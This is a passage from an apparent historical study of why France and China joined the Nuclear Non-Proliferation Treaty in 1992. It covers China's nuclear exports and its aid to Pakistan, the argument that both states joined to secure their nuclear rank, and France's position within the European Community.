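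The timing of China's first change supports the second view, because Chinese leaders became more cautious about the spread of nuclear weapons soon after they had their own. In 1965 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said China would help others with peaceful nuclear energy but that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down requests for such help from Egypt in the late 1960s and from Libya in 1970. A government that really wanted the Third World to have nuclear weapons would probably not have refused both.

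But Third World solidarity still mattered in the 1980s, even when it conflicted with China's other interests. China badly wanted American reactor technology, and American negotiators were pressing it to join the NPT. It made several other concessions but refused this one. *A Gradual Convergence* itself gives China's identification with developing countries as one of the reasons. Zhan's explanation therefore works better for the 1980s than for the 1960s, when China's own programme was at stake.

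### From advocacy to a pledge

China gradually accepted the aim of non-proliferation, long before it accepted the treaty. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it announced that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A 1975 study by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, suggested that this policy might discourage proliferation, because it implied that nuclear weapons had limited use and that other countries need not fear a Chinese attack. In the early 1970s China signed a protocol to the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

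China had a direct interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because it feared that Japan would acquire them. In interviews in 1971, Zhou Enlai worried that Japan's growing economy and armed forces would lead it to do so, perhaps with American help. Perrin had feared a West German bomb for similar reasons. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, so the treaty offered China some protection, as it did France.

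Official language changed more slowly. In May 1978 People's Daily was still writing about a "conspiracy" to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. Deng Xiaoping, who was then opening China to foreign trade and investment, repeated the old criticism of non-proliferation in February 1979 but no longer argued that more countries should have nuclear weapons. In 1980 China took up its seat in the disarmament committee in Geneva, which no longer had permanent American and Soviet chairmen.

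Historians disagree about when China came to accept the norm against proliferation. Nanthasakulkarn adopts a three-period division in which China accepted the norm from 1960 but kept its distance from the treaty, then began to fit its policy to international rules in 1984. *A Gradual Convergence* finds that Chinese officials still rejected the norm in the early to mid-1980s, and that it took more than another decade to gain wide acceptance. The statement of 1963 makes 1960 look too early. For the years after 1965, the answer depends on whether we judge China by its reluctance to hand out bombs or by its continuing attacks on the treaty.

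China made its clearest commitments during negotiations with the United States. American companies could not sell reactors to China without a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two governments. Talks began in late 1981, but the United States broke them off in 1982 because of China's nuclear exports and its refusal to put them under inspection. China applied to join the IAEA in 1983, when the talks resumed, and became a member on 1 January 1984. It then promised to export nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes and under IAEA safeguards, and to let buyers pass them on only with its consent.

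That month Premier Zhao Ziyang told guests at the White House that China did not "advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation" and did not help others develop nuclear weapons. He had spoken only in the present tense, so American officials asked about the future, and Chinese officials answered privately that Beijing had abandoned Mao's policy for good. Li Peng, then vice premier, said publicly in January 1985 that China had no intention of helping non-nuclear countries to develop nuclear weapons "either at present or in the future". Like the French pledge of 1968, the Chinese pledge left the government to judge its own conduct.

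China had much to gain from an agreement with the United States:

- Deng's plan called for the economy to quadruple in size over twenty years, and power shortages were already leaving factories idle.
- China wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but could not yet design or build such plants itself.
- Its nuclear industry employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people and had to move from mostly military to mostly civilian work.
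- A deal would also show that relations had recovered from the dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan.

*A Gradual Convergence* concludes that American bargaining caused some of the most important changes of the early 1980s. China's reversal on inspections fits this well, since it had rejected the same terms in 1982. Sha gives more credit to Deng's opening, which brought diplomatic relations with nearly all the major powers and changed officials' outlook. The two explanations are linked, because the American offer was valuable to China only after Deng had made foreign technology a priority. American leverage also had limits. The US Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 on conditions that kept it from taking effect, but China kept cooperating with the IAEA.

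### Nuclear exports without inspection

China's new promises should be read alongside its exports in the early 1980s, when it sold nuclear material, without asking for IAEA inspections, to several countries that had refused to join the NPT. *A Gradual Convergence* describes these sales, drawing mainly on surveys by the American proliferation specialist Leonard Spector.

| Buyer | What China sold | Probable use |
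|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Uranium concentrate, uranium hexafluoride, uranium enriched to 20 per cent and heavy water | A programme with civil and military potential |
| Brazil | About 200 kg of uranium enriched to between 3 and 20 per cent | Military nuclear activities |
| South Africa | Low-enriched uranium, uranium hexafluoride and 60 tonnes of heavy water | A pilot enrichment plant and other projects |
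| India | 130–250 tonnes of heavy water between 1982 and 1987 | Reactors that supplied plutonium for weapons |

Enrichment plants process uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, and heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The evidence for the sales is stronger than the evidence for how the materials were used, which the thesis describes as likely or probable.

The list of buyers does not fit a policy of strengthening the Third World against the superpowers. South Africa was under white minority rule. India was a rival, and in 1968 People's Daily had denounced the superpowers' nuclear protection of India. China's nuclear industry was losing state funding and needed foreign currency. Chinese firms negotiated many sales through commercial intermediaries, and the government hardly checked them. Some reports suggest that intermediaries resold material to Argentina and South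 Africa without telling the Chinese suppliers.

These exports went further than the French contracts with Iraq and Pakistan, which provided for inspections. If China had been a party to the NPT, selling uninspected material to these four countries would have violated Article III even on its loosest reading. China's 1984 promise also ruled out such sales. If uninspected heavy water deliveries to India did continue until 1987, China broke that promise for about three years.

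China did apply the new rule to some buyers. In late 1984 and early 1985 it made agreements with Brazil and Argentina that put everything it supplied under IAEA safeguards and barred resale without Chinese approval. But the government had few ways to enforce a general policy. The Foreign Ministry had only a small disarmament division, set up in 1982. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry, which had a financial interest in exports, controlled nuclear trade and relations with the IAEA and did not consult the Foreign Ministry on contracts.

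### Pakistan and Algeria

China's assistance to Pakistan was more serious because it went to a weapons programme. Cooperation grew after India's nuclear explosion in May 1974. The following month, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China had promised support against foreign aggression, including nuclear threats and blackmail.

It is less certain whether Pakistan persuaded China in 1976 to help it build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's former leader, later testified that his greatest achievement was an agreement he reached that June after eleven years of negotiation, but he did not say what it concerned. *A Gradual Convergence* infers from the context that he meant a deal with China for help with the bomb. That is plausible, but the negotiations would have had to begin in 1965, long before the Indian explosion. It is also unclear who in Beijing could have approved such a deal,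 since Zhou Enlai had recently died, Mao was close to death, and Deng was under attack from his rivals.

The best contemporary evidence of China's nuclear aid to Pakistan is a secret US State Department assessment from June 1983, which the government released in 1991. The department firmly concluded that China had assisted Pakistan's effort to develop a nuclear weapons capability. Earlier help had been limited to operating a power reactor in Karachi, but the department now believed that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material and "possibly also nuclear device design".

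American press reports in 1984 went further, claiming that China had given Pakistan a complete bomb design. According to one report, it was the design China had tested on a missile in October 1966. *A Gradual Convergence* says that China probably transferred a design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, and that declassified documents and interviews with American officials confirmed the press accounts. In 1997 the US arms control agency reported that, before joining the NPT, China had substantially helped Pakistan to develop nuclear explosives. There is therefore good evidence that China helped the weapons programme in some way. The claim that it transferred a full design and bomb material rests on American intelligence, and the 1983 assessment treated design help only as a possibility.

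Much of this probably happened before Zhao's pledge of January 1984. But that spring, reports emerged that Chinese scientists had recently visited Kahuta, the plant where Pakistan enriched uranium for weapons. China's Foreign Ministry rejected American inquiries and called the visit an information-gathering mission within a long-running technical exchange. Chinese officials later said privately that the visitors were low-level and that China would stop such exchanges. In the spring of 1985, an American envoy presented a written summary of China's commitments, which reportedly included a promise not to help Pakistan's weapons programme in any way. The envoy said the Chinese agreed to it orally but refused to sign it.

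*A Gradual Convergence* suggests that Chinese officials were new to the subject and may not have thought of exchanges on uranium enrichment as encouraging proliferation. Western suppliers had only recently agreed on what counted as sensitive technology. These circumstances might excuse a visit to Kahuta, but hardly the supply of a bomb design. Pakistan was China's partner against India, and Chinese scientists also learned from the exchanges. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* points out that some of China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s would clearly have violated the NPT had China been a party.

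The Algerian case is weaker evidence that China helped with weapons. China agreed in 1983 to build a heavy-water research reactor in Algeria, which had not joined the NPT, and the project became public only in 1991. Such a reactor can produce plutonium, and the secrecy raised suspicion in the United States that Algeria wanted a bomb. The reactor is well documented, but the allegation that it had a military purpose remains unproven, and Algeria accepted IAEA inspection of it in 1992. Nanthasakulkarn counts China's dealings with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan as violations of the non-proliferation regime that damaged China's image. China was not yet bound by the treaty, so the charge has to rest on China's own pledges and on wider international expectations.

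### Accepting the aim and refusing the treaty

China continued to call the treaty discriminatory throughout these changes. Zhao did so again in 1984, when he repeated his pledge to China's legislature. In June 1985 Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, argued that it was "one-sided" to worry only about new countries getting the bomb, because proliferation also included the growth and improvement of existing arsenals. Chinese officials believed that this growth led to the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries built them when the superpowers threatened them, as China had done. On this view, the superpowers had to act first and China bore little responsibility for stopping the spread.

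The argument clearly suited a country with a small arsenal and an industry looking for export sales. But it was close to Mitterrand's position and, like his, was compatible with joining the NPT, so it cannot by itself explain why China stayed out.

China stayed out partly because of domestic politics. In the early 1980s Deng was still consolidating his power and pushing through market reforms that many in the party opposed. Joining a treaty that Mao's government had denounced as a superpower fraud would have been a visible break with Mao, and *A Gradual Convergence* argues that it would have exposed Deng to attack from conservatives. China could change its policy through speeches, export promises and IAEA membership without taking back its criticism of the treaty.

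China continued in this way for the rest of the decade. In 1985 it volunteered some of its civil nuclear facilities for IAEA inspection, which required little sacrifice. It signed the formal safeguards agreement in 1988, and in 1990 it sent observers to the treaty's fourth review conference. That September, as the conference was ending, People's Daily ran a report under a headline demanding that all nuclear weapons be prohibited and dismantled. Eleven months later, China announced that it had decided in principle to join the treaty.

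## The view that they joined to secure their rank at little cost

One explanation for the two accessions is that France and China secured their rank and gave up little. Both had nuclear weapons and meant to keep them. Each joined as a nuclear-weapon state, a rank that no later nuclear power could obtain, and accepted duties that it had mostly taken on already. The evidence that they gave up little is strong, especially for France. It is harder to explain why they waited until 1992, because the treaty had offered them the same rank since 1968.

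### What each state gained

The 1967 cut-off date makes the rank exclusive. France and China had the rank before they joined, because the treaty's definition does not depend on membership. Joining gave them the powers that go with the rank, and a formal place beside the United States, Britain and Russia in a treaty that about 150 countries had accepted.

The main power is the veto over amendments, which lets France and China deny advantages to other states. For example, moving the 1967 date to admit India as a nuclear-weapon state would need the consent of both. The veto matters less as protection from new duties, since a nuclear-weapon state can decline to ratify an amendment that imposes them.

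Membership also brought a vote at the 1995 extension conference. That vote carried little weight, because the decision was made by majority, no state could veto it, and the treaty had 178 parties by then, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000). Influence over the preparations probably mattered more. Sha Zukang, the former Chinese disarmament ambassador, remarks in his Wilson Center interview that Israel must have watched the conference carefully but had "no say in the outcome". If the treaty had lapsed, the nuclear-weapon states would have lost their legal rank and the other members' promises not to build the bomb.

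Each country also stood to gain something of its own. As a member, China could dispute Taiwan's claim to act in China's name. France could end an awkward position in Europe. The list of members annexed to Cabanel's (1992) *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité* included all twelve European Community countries except France. Yet France had initiated the Community leaders' declaration on non-proliferation in June 1990, as the government told a deputy in the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*.

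### What each state gave up

The list of obligations is short for a nuclear-weapon state, and most of them matched existing policy.

| Obligation | Effect on France | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Not to help others get the bomb (Article I) | Made the 1968 pledge legally binding | Made the 1984 pledge legally binding |
| Not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
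| Inspections at home (Article III) | None required; a voluntary agreement was already in force | None required; a voluntary agreement was already in force |
| Safeguards on nuclear exports (Article III) | Already French policy | Made the 1984 promise legally binding |
| Negotiations on disarmament (Article VI) | France kept its conditions of 1983 | China called on the largest arsenals to move first |
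| Nuclear tests | No ban | No ban |

The French government assessed the treaty in much the same way. In January 1992 Roland Dumas, the foreign minister, presented the bill on which Cabanel reported, with an article-by-article explanation of the treaty. He assured the Senate that accession would bring France no additional constraints or inspections and require no new rules on nuclear exports. Accession would not change the legal position on testing either, and he noted that the nuclear powers already in the treaty had continued to test since it began. He said France would continue to carry out the minimum number of tests its deterrent required.

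Cabanel's report is a useful check, because a government asking parliament to approve a treaty has reason to play down the burdens. He examined the bill for the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee, which followed his advice and approved it on 15 April 1992. He called accession "an essentially political gesture" and expected its effect on France to be "relatively limited", because France had already adapted its own rules to the aims of non-proliferation. A much later report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, dates French compliance with the treaty's terms from about 1978.

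Cabanel did find one real change, in export policy. France accepted full-scope safeguards at the G7 summit in London in July 1991 and announced the new policy on 24 September. French companies could no longer sign contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba or Israel. Existing contracts remained valid, and France kept the right to make exceptions for the safety of existing plants.

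Cabanel treated this change as a result of the decision to join, while Dumas presented it as a rule France had chosen for itself. Dumas was legally right, since Article III did not clearly require the rule. But even outside the NPT, France would probably have had to accept the rule or break with the other exporters once the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it in April 1992.

Joining exposed France to political pressure over nuclear testing. The treaty's preamble recalls the aim of ending all nuclear tests, but Cabanel noted that a preamble mainly helps to interpret a treaty and lacks the force of its articles. At the 1990 review conference, however, Mexico and other non-aligned countries had declared that extending the treaty in 1995 would depend on quickly concluding a complete test ban. As a member, France would have to deal with that demand. President Mitterrand suspended French tests a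 week before the committee met, and Cabanel complained that this had lost France some of its bargaining power. He wanted any future ban to allow occasional tests to check that French weapons still worked. France resumed testing in 1995, while a member of the NPT, and stopped for good in 1996.

China potentially gave up more by joining, because it had helped Pakistan's weapons programme. After March 1992 any further help of that kind would violate Article I, even though Pakistan was not a member. Chinese exporters also became legally obliged to require inspections, which had previously been only a government promise that officials barely enforced. These limits were a serious sacrifice if China wanted to continue its dealings of the early 1980s, but a small one if it had already abandoned them, as its officials claimed. China could still follow the looser reading of Article III.

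### What they declared on joining

Neither government changed its position on disarmament. Dumas repeated in the bill that France was ready to take part in nuclear disarmament on the conditions Mitterrand had set in 1983. Britain did not object, though other parties to the treaty could have argued that Article VI gave France no right to set conditions. In June 1991 a member of Parliament asked what the French government had told Britain about taking part in the negotiations the treaty called for. The minister answered that France would take part once its conditions had been met, and that Britain welcomed the French decision to join (Hansard, 1991).

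France left these conditions out of the treaty record. The United Nations printed no French declaration when it registered the accession in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Other governments could tell from the conditions what to expect from France, but the conditions did not change its legal obligations.

China set out its position in a five-point statement, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in full. In the first point, China said it was joining because it wanted to bring about the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and maintain international peace, and because it had considered "the aspirations and demands of the large numbers of non-nuclear-weapon countries". In the second, it repeated the 1984 pledge and added that it did not engage in proliferation itself.

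In the third point, China argued that the world could curb proliferation most effectively only after substantial progress in disarmament. It said that progress by the countries with the largest arsenals would create the conditions for an international conference of all the nuclear-weapon states on nuclear disarmament. China thus put its own participation after American and Russian cuts, much as Mitterrand had done for France.

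The fourth point is a list of measures for other nuclear powers as well as China. Besides a treaty on no first use and the withdrawal of weapons stationed abroad, China asked for:

- a legally binding promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries or zones without them
- support for new nuclear-weapon-free zones
- an end to the arms race in space.

China could make these demands without giving up much. It had promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and the demand about weapons abroad was aimed mainly at the United States. The fifth point rejects Taiwan's signature and ratification. Sha later described the whole text as a "statement of reservations", but it did not have the legal effect of reservations.

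Neither government said it was joining to secure its rank. This counts only slightly against the explanation, because both had condemned the treaty for its privileges and could hardly announce that they now wanted to enjoy them. Dumas came closest when he wrote that France intended to assume all its responsibilities. His account of French policy was also selective, since he explained France's refusal to join in 1968 partly by its absence from the Geneva negotiations without mentioning that France had chosen not to take its seat there.

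### The Vienna dinner of September 1992

Membership soon gave both countries access to the private preparations for the 1995 conference. On 23 September 1992, seven weeks after France joined, the American official Norman Wulf hosted a dinner in Vienna for representatives of the five nuclear-weapon states. Burk (1992) recorded the conversation for the US arms control agency in *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States*.

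The three depositary governments briefed France and China on their plans. The British described their efforts to win support for a UN resolution setting up a preparatory committee. The Russians discussed the committee's meetings and stressed the need for suitable rules of procedure for the extension decision. The Americans did not want that decision to depend on the outcome of the treaty review, which would take place at the same conference.

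The dinner shows that membership had a benefit, but it took place too late to show why either country had joined. The Chinese representative's remarks also fit poorly with the idea that China had joined with 1995 in mind. He said China was a recent member and still had to learn about the issues, and he declined to commit to indefinite extension.

When the Russian representative pressed him, he replied with obvious irritation that indefinite extension would amount to continued discrimination between states with and without nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear-weapon states would have to make some movement first. He added that unless the members amended the treaty, it would not attract the "threshold states", countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan that had the bomb or could soon build it. Wulf agreed, but warned that any attempt to amend the treaty could make it unravel.

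A government that had joined to secure its rank should have welcomed indefinite extension, which would make the rank permanent. China's reluctance is therefore evidence against this explanation. It isn't conclusive, since China may have been bargaining, and Burk thought the Chinese feared opposing most developing countries. But according to Sha, the government in Beijing still favoured an extension of only 25 years on the eve of the 1995 conference, and changed its mind after its delegation had reached New York. He remembers France as a strong supporter of indefinite extension, so French conduct fits the explanation better.

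### An offer unchanged since 1968

All these gains were available when the treaty opened for signature. The French government knew what it was refusing, because Perrin had advised the foreign minister in 1967 that France would have full standing as a nuclear power if it signed. The offer stayed the same for 23 years, so it cannot by itself explain why both governments first rejected it and then accepted it.

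Joining may have become easier for France and China, but both still waited years to do so. Soutou finds that France supported non-proliferation more firmly as its own nuclear arsenal advanced, and by 1978 it was largely following the treaty's terms without having joined. It then waited thirteen more years to announce that it would join. China made its main pledge and joined the IAEA in 1984, but waited another seven years to announce that it would join the treaty.

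France's attitude to the 1963 test ban also shows that light obligations were not enough to make it join a treaty. The ban does not cover underground tests, the only kind France had carried out since 1975. France had therefore observed the treaty's main prohibition for about seventeen years without joining when Cabanel suggested in 1992 that it could now consider doing so.

### Whether the rank became more valuable

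Defenders of the explanation can reply that the rank was worth more in 1991 than in 1968, because the extension conference was approaching and the end of the Cold War was changing what it meant to be in or out of the treaty.

The timing partly supports this reply. Dumas told the Senate that the preparatory committee would meet in 1993, so 1992 was the last year France and China could join before formal preparations began. Cabanel called the treaty's extension in 1995 an imperative, and he and other senators expected the nuclear powers' assurances on testing to strongly influence the decision. When France joined, the US State Department said that strong international support for the treaty would help get it extended indefinitely.

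These statements show that politicians and officials were thinking about 1995, but they come from senators and an ally. The French government did not give the conference as a reason for joining. Dumas mentioned it only when he summarised Article X. The government described joining, in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, as the logical next step after France's work on joint declarations with its European and G7 partners.

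The end of the Cold War may have raised the rank's value in two ways. France and China had seen the treaty as an instrument of superpower control, and once the superpowers' rivalry faded they could join without appearing to submit to either. Fewer states also remained outside the treaty. South Africa joined in July 1991, and a nuclear power that stayed out was increasingly grouped with India, Israel and Pakistan. Cabanel counted France, South Africa and China among the *irréductibles*, or diehards, whom the new international situation had persuaded to join. This is a plausible reason for a state proud of its rank to join, although neither government gave it.

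Sha's recollections show that China cared about its reputation for cooperation, a kind of standing it could not get from the treaty's legal definition of a nuclear-weapon state. He says China changed its position because "the trend was very clear". The superpowers and their alliances were reaching one arms agreement after another, and China, as a big country, "should at least show our willingness".

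China's later decisions also suggest that it wanted more than legal rank. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, name three treaties that China signed in the 1990s after years of attacking them: the NPT, the convention banning chemical weapons and the test ban treaty of 1996. The chemical weapons convention gives no member special status, and the test ban restricted China's own nuclear programme. A wish for nuclear rank could explain only the decision to join the NPT, but China could have signed all three treaties to improve its reputation.

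### A condition of joining or its cause

France and China almost certainly would not have joined without the rank of nuclear-weapon state, which did not require them to give up their arsenals first. India could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it stayed out.

To show that the rank also caused the decisions, we would need evidence that French or Chinese leaders acted in 1991 because of the veto, the 1967 date or the 1995 vote. Their public explanations contain no such evidence. This view also has to explain why both governments, after refusing for more than twenty years, announced their decisions within three months of each other. It can do this only if the rank had recently become more valuable, and the strongest reasons for thinking so come from the events of 1989 to 1991.

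## The view that events from 1989 to 1991 changed their interests

Between 1989 and 1991 the Cold War ended, Germany reunited, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Western governments also sanctioned China after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the NPT, and China followed in August. On this view, the events of those years changed what the two countries stood to gain by joining or lose by staying out.

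The events of 1989 to 1991 changed both countries' security, made it more awkward to stay outside the treaty, and may have strengthened officials who favoured joining. Any of these effects could have contributed to the decisions to join. Dates help to separate these possible causes, because an event cannot have caused a decision made before it.

### The two announcements

President Mitterrand announced the French decision on 3 June 1991, as part of a plan for arms control and disarmament. The French mission to the United Nations circulated the text in Rochereau de la Sablière's *Letter dated 3 June 1991 from the Charge d'affaires a.i.* (1991). The plan covered chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons as well as missiles, but only one sentence was about joining the NPT. Mitterrand stated that France already applied all the treaty's provisions, had "decided in principle to sign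 it" and hoped that every state would accede.

He gave no explicit reason, but the rest of the plan suggests some. He described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a danger to the whole world. He took credit for wording in the UN cease-fire resolution on Iraq that linked Iraq's disarmament to a wider ban on such weapons in the Middle East. He also wanted the Security Council to back non-proliferation agreements and called on its permanent members to set an example. France and China were the only permanent members outside the NPT, so France could hardly have made this appeal without joining.

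Li Peng announced China's decision on 10 August, during Japanese prime minister Toshiki Kaifu's visit to Beijing. Kaifu raised the subject in their talks, according to the Japanese record, Wilson Center's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991). Li replied that China was already following the treaty in practice, had decided in principle to join, and would announce this right after the meeting. He asked Japan to urge some nuclear-weapon states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but said this was not a condition.

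Li said publicly that China would sign to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* noted that he did not explain how signing would do that. He also repeated that China had never engaged in proliferation, which is very hard to believe given its earlier dealings with Pakistan.

### What came before each decision

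On 8 May 1991, less than four weeks before Mitterrand's announcement, the French government was still considering whether to join the treaty immediately or put off its decision until 1994. A French official, M. Thiobaud, discussed the question that day with a British official, R. H. Smith, according to *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95*, the online NonPro Archive's summary of the British record.

A decision in 1994 could still have made France a member in time to vote at the 1995 conference on extending the treaty. French officials may therefore have regarded the conference as a deadline, which would support the argument that France joined to protect its rank. This is only an inference, because the summary does not mention the conference. Even if the conference explains why France expected to join eventually, it doesn't explain why France acted in 1991.

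| Date | Event | In time to affect France's announcement? | In time to affect China's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | The Chinese army kills protesters in Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| June 1990 | European Community leaders issue a declaration on non-proliferation | Yes | Yes |
| October 1990 | Germany reunites | Yes | Yes |
| January–February 1991 | Coalition forces defeat Iraq | Yes | Yes |
| April 1991 | China's reactor project in Algeria becomes known | Yes | Yes |
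| 29 May 1991 | President George Bush presents an arms control plan for the Middle East | Barely | Yes |
| 3 June 1991 | France announces its decision | – | Yes |
| Later in June 1991 | Iraq blocks the IAEA's second inspection team | No | Yes |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT | No | Yes |
| 31 July 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the START treaty | No | Yes |
| 10 August 1991 | China announces its decision | No | – |
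| Late August 1991 | A failed coup in Moscow hastens the Soviet break-up | No | No |

Both governments had announced decisions in principle by the end of summer 1991, then took months to carry them out. Later events could have reinforced those decisions but could not have prompted either announcement.

### The end of superpower rivalry

France's case for standing apart from the two superpowers lost much of its meaning as the Cold War faded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*, published the day after Mitterrand's announcement. The French government gave parliament a similar explanation in January 1992. Its bill to authorise accession, *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes* (Dumas, 1992), described a new international context in which East-West tensions had eased and the Gulf War had increased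 concern about proliferation.

The superpowers had also begun to reduce their nuclear arsenals, as France and China had demanded since 1968. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of their nuclear arsenals, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Cabanel, 1992). The START treaty then reduced their long-range weapons. By Cabanel's figures, Soviet warheads fell from 10,741 to 7,610 and American ones from 11,714 to 9,480, a cut of about a quarter in the combined total.

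START's cuts made the NPT less objectionable to France, but they cannot have satisfied its old conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START eight weeks after Mitterrand's announcement, although they had been negotiating it for years and France could expect it. Even after the cuts, each would have a far larger arsenal than any third country. Cabanel thought START would probably not change their nuclear forces very much, and valued it mainly for ending a long contest in which each side kept trying to outdo the other. In June 1991 Mitterrand still insisted that the superpowers had further to go before France would join disarmament talks.

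The agreements may have mattered more to China, since Sha Zukang names them among the reasons China changed its position. In the Wilson Center interview he also credits the détente that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. He does not claim that the agreements made China safer, so the superpowers' progress seems to have affected China mostly by making its absence from the treaty look bad.

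German reunification gave France a possible security motive for joining. A larger Germany made it more important that Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons last. The NPT was one of the agreements that upheld it, and that restraint would disappear if the treaty expired after 1995. This reasoning fits what French officials had wanted since the 1960s, but there is little sign that it decided the matter in 1991. Neither Mitterrand's plan nor Dumas's bill mentions it, though officials might have avoided saying in public that they still worried about a close ally. Reunification may have had more effect indirectly, by increasing France's interest in a common European foreign policy that would include Germany.

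### Iraq and the fear of new nuclear powers

French accounts often connect the decision with the Gulf War. A history of the period by the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, calls the war a turning point because of what inspectors found in Iraq afterwards. Seven IAEA missions had visited Iraq by the time Cabanel reported to the Senate in April 1992. He wrote that Iraq had apparently been 12 to 18 months from mastering the technology for a bomb when the fighting began. It had almost finished a factory to make 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, and its equipment was much more advanced than American intelligence had expected.

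The inspectors' discoveries in Iraq cannot explain why France was already weighing immediate accession on 8 May, and they can have played at most a small part in its decision to announce accession on 3 June. The IAEA's second team was still trying to get into Iraqi sites in June, and inspectors got a fuller picture only later.

The Gulf War came early enough to have influenced France's decision. French and American troops had faced weapons that their own countries had sold to Iraq, and France had also sold Iraq the Osirak reactor. French leaders could see the danger of uncontrolled arms sales without the inspectors' reports. Mitterrand drew on this experience in his plan, which called for strict control of arms exports and a UN register of conventional arms sales.

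The Iraqi discoveries would also have been a mixed argument for joining, because they showed that a country could belong to the treaty and still run a secret weapons programme. Cabanel nevertheless argued that joining would strengthen a system that needed universal membership to be effective. The discoveries probably did more to increase French support for stricter controls after June 1991 than to bring France into the treaty.

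The dates are easier to reconcile with this view in China's case. By 10 August 1991, inspections had been under way in Iraq for some time. The Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki's August 1991 Visit to China*, an introduction to the Japanese files, reports that the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told his Japanese counterpart during the visit that North Korea's nuclear activities were a matter of great concern to China too. Qian denied that China had supplied technology for the reactor North Korea was building. But Li did not give North Korea or Iraq as a reason for joining the NPT. He asked Japan to support North Korea's proposal for a nuclear-free zone on the Korean peninsula, while Kaifu insisted that North Korea accept IAEA inspections.

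The collapse of the Soviet Union created the most obvious risk that new nuclear powers would suddenly emerge. Cabanel counted about 200 missile silos in Ukraine, 100 heavy missiles in Kazakhstan and 50 mobile missiles in Belarus. But this danger became acute only after the failed coup of August 1991, by which time France and China had both announced their decisions to join. The danger gave the French parliament another reason to approve a decision Mitterrand had already made.

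### France alone in the European Community

France's isolation in the European Community is the best-documented reason for its timing. According to the NonPro Archive summary of the 8 May conversation, French officials' concerns included being alone among Community members on this issue as the Community moved towards a common foreign and security policy. Dumas later gave parliament the same reason, writing that France had acceded in anticipation of such a policy. A private British record made before the announcement thus matches the French government's later public explanation, which is unusually good evidence in this case.

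France had been the only European Community member outside the NPT since May 1975, when West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ratified it and brought the number of members inside to eight of nine. This did little harm for sixteen years, because each member ran its own foreign policy. By 1991 the Community was negotiating the Maastricht treaty, which would commit its twelve members to act together in foreign policy. It would have been hard for them to promote the NPT jointly while one of them refused to join.

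A common foreign policy also created a difficulty for France. The two officials discussed how joining the NPT might affect arguments for leaving nuclear export controls to national governments rather than the Community. If all twelve members had similar export obligations under the treaty, France would find it harder to argue that each should manage its own controls. France joined anyway, which suggests that the political benefits outweighed this difficulty.

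The same conversation helps to settle whether France accepted full-scope safeguards because it was joining the treaty, as Cabanel thought, or chose them separately, as Dumas maintained. NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 177-96*, a second summary of what appears to be the same conversation, reports that France had already decided in principle to move towards full-scope safeguards. Accession was still an open question at that point, which supports Dumas, at least about the order of the two decisions.

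Existing business with countries that refused full inspection held French officials back. France had contracts to supply India with nuclear fuel, which came up for renewal, and an agreement in principle with Pakistan that had not yet led to firm contracts. The officials also disagreed with the suggestion to announce the export policy at the G7 summit in London that July. Smith suggested a joint Anglo-French announcement instead, and Thiobaud was interested. France accepted the rule at the summit after all and set out its policy in September.

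At a meeting of nuclear exporters recorded on 11 October, officials announced that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the rule, and Italy confirmed that it would follow. Germany, with Australian support, proposed adding the rule to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Several delegations congratulated Britain and France, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). France's decision to act alongside its neighbours supports the European explanation, although Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy were already in the NPT and had also waited until 1991 to adopt the rule.

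Another of Mitterrand's motives was to have France help shape the international order after the Cold War. On 29 May President Bush proposed a plan to control weapons in the Middle East, and France published its own plan five days later. French officials described it as complementary to Bush's, but they told journalists that Bush had not been ambitious enough and had favoured Israel. In July Mitterrand opposed a G7 working group on arms sales and proliferation because he wanted the United Nations to do the work.

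France cannot have got the idea of joining the NPT from the American plan, since Thiobaud was discussing membership three weeks before the plan appeared. The plan may have encouraged Mitterrand to choose early June. Claire Tréan wrote in the newspaper Le Monde that joining should make France's statements on disarmament more credible. France needed that credibility if it was going to offer an alternative to the American plan, which itself called on Middle Eastern states to join the NPT.

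### China after the 1989 sanctions

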